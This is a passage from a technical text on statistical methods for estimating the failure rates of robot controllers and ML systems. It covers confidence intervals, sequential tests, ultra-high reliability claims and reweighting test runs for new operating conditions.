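Fewer runs than this are enough. Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper-Pearson interval achieves the same precision with at most 9,701 runs, the number needed in the worst case, when half of the runs fail. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) provides the analysis of interval widths behind this figure. If the true rate is near the robot's 5.5 percent, about 2,000 runs are enough. To take advantage of this, a tester can run a pilot test, compute an interval for the rate, and make the main test large enough for whichever rate in that interval requires the most runs. The tester has to split the allowed error $d$ between the pilot interval and the main test.

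Okamoto's bound is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers scores other than 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality can therefore be used for a severity score between 0 and 1, such as the one in *SafeVLA-Bench*, for which the binomial intervals are invalid. For scores between $a$ and $b$, the margin grows in proportion to $b - a$, which can make the result useless. In one set of 10,000 runs, GS and colleagues measured a mean reward of 21.7, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a guaranteed minimum of −278.3. Their figures imply that the bound allowed for a reward range of 20,000 points, although typical rewards were far closer together. For such scores, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which uses the whole distribution of observed scores and gives an interval as little as half as wide.

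### Relative error for rare failures

A margin of one percentage point is useful for a rate of 5 percent. For a rate of 0.01 percent it is nearly worthless, because the interval would extend up to about 1 percent, a hundred times the true rate. For rare failures, the tester should set the error as a share of the rate itself. Dividing the standard error by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{SE}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

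The product $pN$ is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a failure rate of 0.0001, that takes about a million runs. On a physical robot, at one minute per run, the testing would take almost two years without interruption.

The robot's 5,470 collisions give a relative standard error of 1.3 percent. A retest with a safety function produced only seven harmful failures, so its relative standard error is about 38 percent. A tester can get more failures from the same number of runs by using importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often and corrects for this afterwards.

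### When no run ends in harm

If the harmful-failure rate is $p$, the probability of $N$ runs without harm is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can therefore claim a rate below 0.3 percent. To claim a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. (This bound puts the whole 5 percent of error on one side. The two-sided interval in the table above reserves half of it for the lower limit, so its upper limit is about 3.7 divided by $N$.)

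A single failure raises the requirement considerably. GS and colleagues list the smallest tests that support a claim of at most 5 percent failures with 90 percent confidence:

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer the observed rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show that the true rate is below it. A controller that is much safer than required therefore needs relatively few runs, while one that barely meets the requirement may need thousands.

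The bound from a clean record also depends on how reliably the check detects harm. If the check detects only half of the harmful runs, the recorded rate is half the true one, and the bound on the true rate doubles to $6/N$. If the check never detects a certain kind of harm, even a large number of clean runs gives no evidence about how often that harm occurs.

### Very high reliability

Some systems must be so reliable that testing them would take many more than the 3 million runs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from a civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a system installed on all 1,000 aircraft in a fleet has roughly a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

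They then ask what a period of operation without failure can show. Assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no particular belief about that rate. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of at least another $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To show an even chance of lasting a billion hours, we would have to test the system for a billion hours without failure. That would take about 114,000 years with one machine, or 114 years with 1,000 machines tested in parallel.

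Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. One response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which a safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

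Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had meant any such number. The limit depends on how much testing is feasible, and cheaper computing had made it possible to test for lower failure rates. On a real car, 3 million one-minute parking attempts would take more than five years. A thousand simulated cars running in parallel at normal speed would finish in 50 hours. As the sampling error shrinks, the remaining doubts are whether the simulator behaves like the real machine and whether the check for harm is correct.

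### What prior belief adds

The billion-hour figure follows from the assumption that engineers start with no useful knowledge of the failure rate. They usually have some, for instance from earlier versions of the product, and can include it by using Bayesian statistics. They express their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the test results.

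A simple prior shows how this works. Suppose the observer's initial belief is the same as if they had already watched $b$ clean runs, so that the probability of a failure rate above $x$ is $(1-x)^b$. After $N$ actual clean runs it is

$$(1-x)^{b+N}.$$

To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below one in a million, the observer needs $b + N$ to be about 3 million. If the prior is equivalent to 2.9 million clean runs, a test of 100,000 runs is enough, but almost all of the confidence then comes from the prior.

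Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with an example in hours. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the system already has a 45.8 percent chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins, and the test raises that to 50 percent. They conclude that an observer can be confident of very high reliability after a short test only if they were nearly as confident before it.

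A good record with similar products gives only limited support for such a strong prior. If a development method has met its target in all $n$ previous projects, and the observer started without an opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a network retrained on new data.

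Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, address experts who can state only part of their belief. For example, an expert might say only that they are 99 percent sure a controller fails in fewer than one run in 100,000. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this statement assigns the remaining 1 percent to a controller that always fails. The probability of failure on the next run is then about 1 percent, a thousand times the rate the expert named, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the expert is wrong. Even a few clean test runs help, because they rule out a controller that always fails, although confirming a rate of one in 100,000 would take far more.

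### Stopping when the results look good

All the intervals so far assume that the tester fixed the number of runs without looking at the results, so they may not hold if the tester checks along the way and stops at a favourable moment. GS and colleagues used a fixed 10,000 runs in their own experiments, but they suggest that others could save effort by adding runs only while approval still looks feasible. Using their table with this approach would break the guarantee.

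A controller that fails in exactly 5 percent of runs, right at the limit, has a 9.9 percent chance of getting through 45 runs without failing, in line with the promised 90 percent confidence. Suppose that a tester who sees one failure continues to 77 runs, then to 105 and 132 if necessary, and approves the controller as soon as the results fit any row of the table. The chance of approval rises to 14.5 percent, then 17.6, then 19.9. By the fourth check it is about twice the 10 percent that the tester reports, because every additional check gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck.

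Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is also invalid, though less obviously. The interval's width depends on the observed fraction, so a lucky streak affects both the estimate and when the test ends. Budde and colleagues show that the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guarantee when used this way. They surveyed ten software tools that let the user specify a precision instead of a number of runs, and only two used a provably valid method by default.

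Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. The oldest is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 and 5 percent. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the results' probability under the unacceptable rate to their probability under the acceptable rate. A failure is five times as likely under the unacceptable rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. A run without a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The tester approves the controller if the ratio falls to 1/9 and rejects it if the ratio reaches 9. These limits give roughly a 10 percent chance of rejecting a controller with the acceptable rate and the same chance of approving one with the unacceptable rate.

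In this example, a controller with no failures passes after 54 runs, and each failure adds about 39 clean runs to the requirement. Two failures within the first 26 runs lead to rejection. The fixed test needed nine fewer clean runs, 45, but did not allow the tester to continue after a failure. If the true failure rate is between 1 and 5 percent, the test does not guarantee which decision it will reach, so the tester must be willing to accept either.

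Wald's test produces a decision but no interval. A tester who wants an interval at every stage can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with the stated probability. Each interval is wider than a fixed-$N$ interval for the same number of runs, but the tester may stop at any time for any reason.

Robotics researchers have evaluated sequential tests mainly for comparing two controllers. In simulations, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) found that an ordinary fixed-sample test, applied repeatedly as results came in, declared false differences more often than its stated error rate, while the study's sequential tests stayed within theirs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests reached decisions with far fewer runs than the fixed batches they replaced, and that giving partial credit for unfinished tasks could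 reduce the number further. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several controllers and needs fewer runs than a plain Bonferroni correction.

### Sample sizes in recent practice

In one of the most careful recent examples, GS and colleagues tested 12 controllers, one for each combination of four training methods and three simulated tasks. They counted a run as a failure if the controller missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget, so their failure rate is one minus the success rate as O'Brien and colleagues define it. They ran each controller 10,000 times at each noise setting. To pass, a controller needed a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate of at most 5 percent, at 90 percent confidence and with a Bonferroni correction for nine noise settings.

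Without noise, only two of the 12 controllers passed. One failed in 0.81 percent of runs, with an upper bound of 1.04 percent, and the other failed in 2.87 percent, with an upper bound of 3.28 percent. Some of the rejected controllers were very good at the task. One completed it in 98.5 percent of runs but broke the safety budget in 99.8 percent.

In the closest decision, a controller that failed in 4.60 percent of runs was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10 percent. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the controller would have passed. With four times as many runs and the same observed rate, it would have passed even with the correction. The controller may well meet the limit, but 10,000 runs were too few to show that it does.

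Even a precise result applies only to the conditions tested. When GS and colleagues added a moderate amount of noise to the sensor readings, the failure rate of the controller that had passed rose from 2.87 percent to 38.89 percent. The sampling margin without noise was less than half a percentage point, so the change in conditions mattered far more than the sampling error.

Experiments on physical robots use far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on robot hands. Only 70 state how many trials a reported rate is based on, and 19 of the 89 papers with a real-robot experiment never give the number. Where papers report the number of trials per task or condition, the most common figure is 10 and the median is 15. More papers have reported the number of trials since 2025, but that number has not grown.

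At 15 trials, a success rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. A robot that harms nothing in ten trials could still have a harmful-failure rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Abuelsamen also calculates that 20 trials per condition cannot distinguish two controllers whose success rates are 20 points apart. Estimating a single rate to within 10 points takes about 100 trials.

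Some groups handle sampling uncertainty better. Abuelsamen cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) that makes 50 real and 200 simulated runs for each controller, task and condition. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which language models designed the training of robot controllers, with ten attempts per task. The paper reports 95 percent Wilson intervals, and four successes in ten give an interval from 17 to 69 percent. Each attempt includes designing and training a new controller, so the rates describe the design method rather than the reliability of any one controller.

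The time and labor required for physical runs explain much of the difference between simulated and physical tests. Under Abuelsamen's proposed protocol, comparing two controllers on three tasks takes 942 physical runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Sequential tests could reduce the number of runs. Abuelsamen reports that Snyder and others needed 80 trials to detect a difference with pass-or-fail scoring, but only 18 with scores for partial progress. This reduction does not generally apply to harmful failures, because a partial-progress score measures how much of the task the robot completed and may be high even if the robot injured someone.

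## Predicting rates under new operating conditions

A confidence interval applies to the distribution that the test scenarios came from, and few buyers use a controller under exactly that distribution. If most obstacles in a buyer's workshop moved slowly, the 2019 robot's task-failure rate there would be higher than the 4.18 percent measured in its test. The buyer could run a new test, or keep the old runs and change how much each one counts, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

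### From cells to a prediction

Divide the scenario domain into $D$ cells that do not overlap and together cover it. Let $o_d$ be the operating probability of cell $d$, meaning the chance that a scenario met in use falls in that cell. Every scenario belongs to exactly one cell, so the harmful-failure rate in operation is

$$p_H^{\text{op}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} o_d \, E_{\text{op}}[h(x) \mid x \text{ in cell } d].$$

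This is exact, but it contains the harm rate inside each cell during operation, which nobody has measured. The method substitutes the rate from the test. If $k_d$ of the $N_d$ test runs in cell $d$ ended in harm, the prediction is

$$\hat p_H^{\text{op}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} o_d \, \frac{k_d}{N_d}.$$

The success rate and task-failure rate follow in the same way from their own counts, and the three predictions add up to 1.

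The parking car scrapes its neighbour only in gaps shorter than 5.5 metres. If one cell covers those gaps and another covers longer ones, the tested scrape rates are 100 percent and 0 percent. On a street where half the gaps are shorter than 5.5 metres, the method correctly predicts a scrape rate of 50 percent.

The tester can find the operating probabilities without new runs. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a vehicle's perception network tested in Palo Alto and used in Seattle, where weather records could supply the probability of rain. They assume these probabilities are known; errors in them are separate from errors in the method.

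Reweighted estimates also assume that operation stays inside the tested domain. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers, something changes partway through a run, and the success rate of one controller, Cosmos-Policy, fell from 77.4 to 59.3 percent. Reweighting runs from a domain in which nothing changes mid-run could not have predicted this drop, because none of those runs include such a change.

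Each cell must contain at least one test run, since otherwise $k_d/N_d$ is undefined, but a single run can only give an estimated rate of 0 or 100 percent. O'Brien's dissertation assumes the worst outcome in untested cells, which adds their whole operating probability to the predicted failure rate. This increase may be small even when many cells are empty. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) points out that, for image classifiers, most empty cells will stay empty because no plausible image falls in them.

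The remaining assumption is that the average outcome in a cell is the same in operation as in the test. This holds if every scenario in the cell has the same outcome, or if scenarios in operation are distributed within the cell as they were in the test. In a partially observed domain, the unrecorded conditions must also stay the same. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, tried the method on a pedestrian detector in such a domain. They tested the detector on one collection of driving images and predicted its detection rate for other mixes of daylight and crowd size. According to the dissertation, the errors were 0.5 to 2 percentage points for pedestrians off the road and 2 to 5 points for those in the road. For two image collections from other sources, the errors reached 10 points. The cells did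 not record many of the ways those images differed, which probably explains much of the increase.

### The test on the robot

For the robot, O'Brien and colleagues divided each of the three scenario variables into ten equal bands. This gave 1,000 cells, each 1 inch per second by 1 second by 5 inches, with about 100 of the 100,000 test runs in each. They then defined four new operating conditions. The obstacle's start time stayed uniform from 0 to 10 seconds, while its speed and the robot's goal varied as follows:

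| Condition | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uniform, 0 to 10 | uniform, 0 to 30 |
| 2 | uniform, 0 to 10 | uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 3 | Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 4 | Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Gaussian, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

Condition 1 avoids the goals where the robot collided, and condition 2 concentrates on them. Conditions 3 and 4 also shift the obstacle's speed toward the slow values at which the robot ran out of time.

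Under condition 2, goals range from 30 to 50 inches, which covers 40 percent of the domain, or 400 of the 1,000 cells. Each of those cells had a testing probability of 1/1,000 and now has an operating probability of 1/400, so it counts 2.5 times as much. All the collisions in the test occurred with goals of at least 38.47 inches, so they all lie in this region. The predicted harmful-failure rate is therefore the testing rate of 5.47 percent divided by 0.4, or 13.7 percent. The predicted rate for condition 1 is 0 because none of the collisions lie in its region.

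The published totals also limit the other two rates. Task failures occurred only at speeds of 0.80 inches per second or less, which make up 8 percent of the runs in either goal range, so the task-failure rate in condition 2 is at most about 8 percent. The predicted success rate there must lie between 78 and 86 percent. By the same calculation, it lies between 93 and 98 percent in condition 1. Two buyers of the same network could therefore get very different success rates, and neither would get the 90.35 percent measured in the test.

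To check their predictions, O'Brien and colleagues ran the robot another 100,000 times in each condition. All 12 predicted rates (three in each of four conditions) were within 2 percentage points of the observed rates. The predictions were less accurate in the Gaussian conditions than in the uniform ones, and O'Brien and colleagues expected smaller cells to improve them.

### Why the Gaussian conditions were harder

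Rates under conditions 1 and 2 are unusually easy to predict. Both conditions are uniform, and their shared limit of 30 inches falls exactly on the boundary between two cells. Scenarios within each cell still in use are therefore distributed as they were in the test, so the only remaining error is sampling error.

In conditions 3 and 4, the operating distribution varies within the cells. A Gaussian distribution has no limits, so O'Brien and colleagues moved any draw outside the domain to the nearest edge. The published set-up suggests that this detail mattered most, although this is an inference and they do not discuss it. When the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, 6.7 percent of the draws are negative and become a speed of exactly 0. The slowest band, from 0 to 1 inch per second, receives 15.9 percent of the operating probability, so about 42 percent of the band's weight lies at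 a single speed that a uniform test has zero probability of drawing.

A robot that waits for a stationary obstacle runs out of time. To estimate the effect, suppose that every run with a speed of 0.80 or less and a goal beyond 25 inches ends in a task failure, and that no other run does. The task-failure rate in the test would then be 4.0 percent, close to the published 4.18 percent. In condition 3, the method would predict a rate of 0.8 × 15.9, or 12.7 percent, because 80 percent of the uniform runs in the slowest band fail. The true rate would be 13.6 percent, because more than 80 percent of the operating weight in that band is at speeds of 0.80 or less.

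The resulting error of 0.9 points fits the published result, but it depends on where the failures begin. If they had begun at 0.40 inches per second, the same calculation would give an error of 3.3 points, so the 2-point accuracy was partly luck.

Condition 4 also concentrates goals at the far end of the range, where another 6.7 percent of the draws exceed 50 inches and become exactly 50. These again make up 42 percent of the weight of their band, which runs from 45 to 50 inches. The robot collides at some of the goals in that band, so the prediction would be wrong if a goal of exactly 50 inches were more or less dangerous than the band's average goal.

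The smooth part of the Gaussian curve probably caused little error in the prediction. Collisions begin at 38.47 inches, inside the band from 35 to 40. Within the band, 31 percent of the probability lies beyond that point under uniform testing, compared with 29 percent under condition 4. The band has 19 percent of the operating probability, so this difference changes the harmful-failure rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

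### How large the bias can be

The predicted rate can be wrong when a cell contains both good and bad outcomes. Suppose the parking car scrapes in every gap shorter than 5.5 metres and in none that are longer, and the tester uses a single cell for gaps of 5 to 6 metres. Half the test runs in that cell end in a scrape. On a particular street, 50 percent of gaps are from 5 to 5.5 metres, 10 percent are from 5.5 to 6, and the rest are wider. The method gives the cell a weight of 60 percent and predicts that 30 percent of attempts will end in a scrape, but the true figure is 50 percent. More test runs would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not bring it closer to 50 percent.

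If the tester knows nothing about how operation spreads scenarios inside the cells, the rate in a mixed cell could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because all the operating weight might fall on the safe part or all of it on the dangerous part. Let $h_d$ be the tested harm rate in cell $d$. The error from each mixed cell is then at most $o_d$ times the larger of $h_d$ and $1 - h_d$, so

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sum_{\text{mixed } d} o_d \max(h_d, 1 - h_d) \le \sum_{\text{mixed } d} o_d.$$

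The total operating weight of the mixed cells therefore bounds the bias. For task failures in conditions 3 and 4, the mixed cells all lie in the slowest band, so the bound is at most 15.9 points. For collisions in condition 3, the bound could be as high as 75 points, because goals of 35 to 50 inches have three-quarters of the weight and any cell there might be mixed. These bounds are far above the observed errors, so the cells alone guaranteed very little, and the predictions were accurate mainly because the operating distributions were fairly smooth.

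The bound also treats a cell as pure when all its test runs ended the same way. But a hundred runs without harm show only that the cell's harm rate under test conditions is probably below 3 percent. Any harmful scenarios that the test missed could make up most of the cell's scenarios in operation.

A tester who knows more about the operating distribution can limit the harm rate much more tightly. If the test sampled a cell uniformly and the operating density inside it never exceeds $R$ times its average there, the harm rate in operation is at most $R h_d$. For speeds between 1 and 2 inches per second in condition 3, $R$ is about 1.17, so a cell with a tested collision rate of 20 percent can have a rate of at most about 23.5 percent in operation. The slowest band has no such limit, because so much of its operating weight falls on speed 0. The simplest remedy is to give speed 0 its own cell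 and run some tests there.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same weighted sum for networks that classify inputs. They state that they assume inputs to be uniform within each cell. When a cell contains examples from more than one class, they set its failure rate to 100 percent. This conservative rule adds little to the estimated failure rate when the cells are small, as in their main example, which divides a unit square into 62,500 cells. With the robot's much larger cells, the same rule could raise the predicted collision rate in condition 3 to as much as 75 percent.

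The example also shows why the weights matter. The classifier's error rate was 0.30 percent when all the cells counted equally, but 0.49 percent when they were weighted by their operating probabilities. The weighted rate was higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes.

### The variance of a reweighted rate

A reweighted prediction also has sampling error, because each cell's rate comes from a limited number of runs. The estimated rate in cell $d$ has variance $h_d(1-h_d)/N_d$, and multiplying the rate by the weight $o_d$ multiplies its variance by $o_d^2$. The variance of the prediction is therefore

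$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_H^{\text{op}}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{o_d^2 \, h_d (1 - h_d)}{N_d}.$$

Owen's *Variance reduction* (2018) gives this formula for stratified sampling, in which the tester decides beforehand how many runs each cell receives. O'Brien and colleagues instead sampled the whole domain and sorted the runs into cells afterwards. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and use it to sort respondents into groups whose true sizes they know from a census. Richard Valliant explains that it can reduce variance, as well as the bias that arises when a survey covers some groups poorly. The formula still applies if the tester treats the counts $N_d$ as fixed once the runs are complete.

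The weights enter as squares, so a prediction becomes much less precise when operation concentrates on a few cells. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of runs:

$$n_e = \frac{1}{\sum_d o_d^2 / N_d}.$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs, drawn directly from the operating distribution, that would give the same precision. For the robot's 100,000 runs, it is about 60,000 in condition 1, 40,000 in condition 2, 26,000 in condition 3 and 42,000 in condition 4. With an effective sample size of 26,000, sampling error alone should produce a difference of less than 0.7 percentage points between the predicted and observed rates in 95 percent of cases. An error close to 2 points would therefore suggest bias within the cells.

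The loss can be far greater if a factory always uses the robot for one narrow job, because all its operating probability might then be in a single cell. The effective sample size would be about 100, and even if none of those 100 runs ended in harm, the harmful-failure rate could be as high as 3 percent.

A large effective sample size can also be misleading. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines the approximations behind the usual formula and criticises it for ignoring the quantity being estimated. The same weighted runs can give a good estimate of one quantity and a poor estimate of another. Suppose a robot does 99 percent of its work evenly across the domain and the remaining 1 percent in one cell. Its effective sample size is about 91,000, but if all the collisions happen in that cell, the predicted harmful-failure rate depends on about 100 runs.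 The tester can avoid this problem by applying the variance formula separately to each of the three rates.

Like the normal approximation for a single rate, the variance formula fails when no run ends in harm, because the estimated uncertainty is then 0. A bound for that case follows from the probability of a clean test. If the true harm rates in the cells are $h_d$, the probability that no run ends in harm is the product of all the $(1-h_d)^{N_d}$. For this to be at least 5 percent, the sum of all the $N_d h_d$ can be no more than about 3. The worst case puts all that harm in the cell where each test run has the most operating weight, so at 95 percent confidence

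$$p_H^{\text{op}} \le 3 \, \max_d \frac{o_d}{N_d}.$$

When every run has the same weight, this is the usual $3/N$. For the factory with a single cell, it gives 3/100 again. Like the variance formula, it does not account for bias within the cells.

### Weighting each run separately

A tester can avoid cells entirely by giving each run its own weight. Let $q(x)$ be the testing density and $o(x)$ the operating density at scenario $x$. Then

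$$p_H^{\text{op}} = \int h(x)\, o(x)\, dx = \int h(x)\, \frac{o(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx = E_{x \sim q}\!\left[h(x)\, \frac{o(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The tester weights each harmful run by the ratio $w(x) = o(x)/q(x)$, adds up the weights and divides by the total number of runs. In condition 2 the ratio is 2.5 for goals of 30 inches or more and 0 for the rest, which again gives 13.7 percent. In condition 3 the ratio depends on the speed and is about 5 at 3 inches per second and about 0.06 at 9 inches per second. The ratio can vary within what would have been a single cell, so the estimate has no within-cell bias.

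This requires the testing density to be positive wherever operation can produce harm (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). A uniform test meets the condition wherever the operating distribution has a density. But in condition 3, the speed is exactly 0 with a probability of 6.7 percent, which is a point mass that no density can represent. The test runs never land on that speed, so the estimate leaves out this 6.7 percent of operation. In condition 4, which has point masses in both the speed and the goal, it leaves out 13 percent.

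The three predicted rates in condition 3 would then add up to only about 93 percent, which at least reveals that something is missing. Many users divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of runs. This self-normalised version forces the rates to add up to 100 percent and so hides the gap. With the simple pattern of task failures used above, the methods compare as follows in condition 3:

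| Method | Task-failure rate |
|---|---|
| True rate under the assumed pattern | 13.6% |
| Cells | 12.7% |
| Density ratios | 6.9% |
| Density ratios, self-normalised | 7.4% |

The cells do much better here because they assign the weight at speed 0 to nearby runs, most of which fail in the same way. If the Gaussian draws had stayed inside the domain without clipping, only the cell estimates would have been biased. A sensible approach is to use density ratios for the smooth part of the operating distribution and test the point masses separately.

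Weights can also become very unequal, especially when many variables change at once, because the ratios for independent variables multiply. In Owen's project-planning example with ten random task times, a first attempt sampled each time from a distribution with four times its normal mean. The 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run had 43 percent of the total weight. The robot's weights are much less extreme, never above 5 in any of the four conditions, because its domain is bounded and only two variables change.

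### When harm is rare

An error of 2 percentage points is tolerable for the 13.7 percent collision rate in condition 2, where it changes the expected number of collisions by about a seventh, but it is useless for judging a much safer controller. With a safety function, the robot had a harmful-failure rate of 0.007 percent under the testing distribution. At that rate, a machine that makes 1,000 runs a day causes harm about once every two weeks. If the rate were 2 points higher, it would cause harm about 20 times a day. A buyer who has a prediction accurate only to within 2 points cannot tell which of these to expect.

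The published agreement therefore supports the method for rates of several percent, but it gives little support for a claim that harm will be rare in new conditions. The cell bound guarantees a bias below 0.01 percentage points only if the mixed cells have a total operating weight of less than about 0.01 percent. When operation includes the far goals, the mixed cells among the robot's 1,000 cells have a much larger total weight than that.

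The density ratio offers a better guarantee for small rates. If it never exceeds $R$, then

$$p_H^{\text{op}} \le R \, p_H^{\text{test}},$$

because no harmful run can count more than $R$ times. Seven harmful failures in 100,000 runs give a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.014 percent. In condition 2, where $R$ is 2.5, the harmful-failure rate would be at most 0.036 percent, wherever in the goal range those seven failures lie. In condition 3 the smooth part of the distribution adds at most 0.07 percent, but the untested 6.7 percent of runs at speed 0 could all be harmful as far as the test can show. About 2,000 harmless runs at that speed would reduce its contribution to 0.01 percent.

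If simulated runs take little time, the tester can also skip the prediction and draw new scenarios directly from the operating distribution. O'Brien and colleagues did this to check their method, with 400,000 runs, four times as many as in the original test. Reweighting saves more testing when each run takes a physical robot several minutes, or when one test has to serve many buyers whose conditions differ and change with the seasons.

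## Choosing the variables and the cells

Scenarios in a small cell resemble each other, so their distribution within the cell during operation matters less. But smaller cells mean more cells, and because the number of test runs is limited, each cell gets fewer runs on average. The tester has to choose which scenario variables to divide, how finely to divide them, and how many runs to make in each cell.

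### Small cells and empty cells

The robot's 100,000 runs averaged about 100 per cell, and each additional variable divided into ten bands would reduce that average by a factor of ten. If $N$ runs are spread uniformly at random over $D$ equal cells, the chance that a particular cell gets no runs is about $e^{-N/D}$.

| Variables | Cells | Runs per cell | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | none |
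| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | almost none |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

With six variables, 95 percent of the cells that are not empty contain only a single run.

Narrowing the bands reduces the bias slowly. Only mixed cells cause bias, and if the failures fill one region with a smooth boundary, the mixed cells are those the boundary crosses. Halving the width of every band roughly halves the share of the domain in those cells, but it multiplies the total number of cells by 8 with three variables and by 64 with six.

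Splitting cells hardly increases the random error in the prediction as long as each cell still contains several runs. If a tester splits a cell into equal halves, each half has half the operating weight and about half the runs, so their two variance terms add up to roughly the original one. Uneven counts add only about 1 percent to the variance at 100 runs per cell and 13 percent at 10. The serious problem with small cells is that many of them end up empty.

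There are several ways to treat an empty cell, and they can give very different answers. Suppose the robot had six variables, a harmful-failure rate of 5.47 percent, and an operating distribution identical to the testing distribution. The correct prediction is then 5.47 percent, but 100,000 runs would give these results:

| Treatment of empty cells | Predicted harmful-failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as harmful | 91.0% |
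| Count them as harmless | 0.5% |
| Leave them out and rescale the rest | 5.5% |
| Report them separately | 0.5% harmful, 90.5% unknown |

Treating empty cells as failures protects a buyer who needs an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is useful only if those cells have little operating weight. Rescaling works in this example because chance alone determined which cells are empty. It can be badly wrong if the controller will operate mostly in cells that the test rarely reached, because the cells with data may behave differently. A later chapter of O'Brien's dissertation uses the separate category and reports the probability of an unknown outcome alongside the predicted rates.

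A tester can also merge an empty cell with its neighbours, which brings back some of the bias, or make new runs in the empty cells with the most operating weight. Neither remedy helps much when there are a million cells. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving, named the large number of scenario variables as a key limitation when estimating failure probabilities.

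### Deciding how many runs each cell gets

In stratified sampling, the tester chooses how many runs to make in each cell, whereas chance determined these numbers in the 2019 test. Let $W_d$ be the probability of cell $d$ under the distribution of interest, $h_d$ its harmful-failure rate, and $n_d$ the number of runs in it. The variance of the estimated overall harmful-failure rate is the sum of $W_d^2 h_d(1-h_d)/n_d$ over all cells, as it is for a reweighted rate.

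Proportional allocation gives each cell a share of the $N$ runs equal to its probability, so $n_d = N W_d$. To see what this gains, split the variance of ordinary random sampling into two parts:

$$\frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_d W_d h_d(1-h_d) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_d W_d (h_d - p_H)^2.$$

The last sum comes from chance variation in how many runs land in the dangerous cells. Proportional allocation removes that sum and leaves the other terms unchanged, so it never increases the variance. It helps most when harm rates differ widely between cells.

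Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the variance for a given total number of runs. It sets

$$n_d \propto W_d\sqrt{h_d(1-h_d)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_H) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_d W_d\sqrt{h_d(1-h_d)}\right)^2.$$

A cell gets more runs if it has a high probability or if its outcomes are hard to predict. A cell where every run ends the same way gets none.

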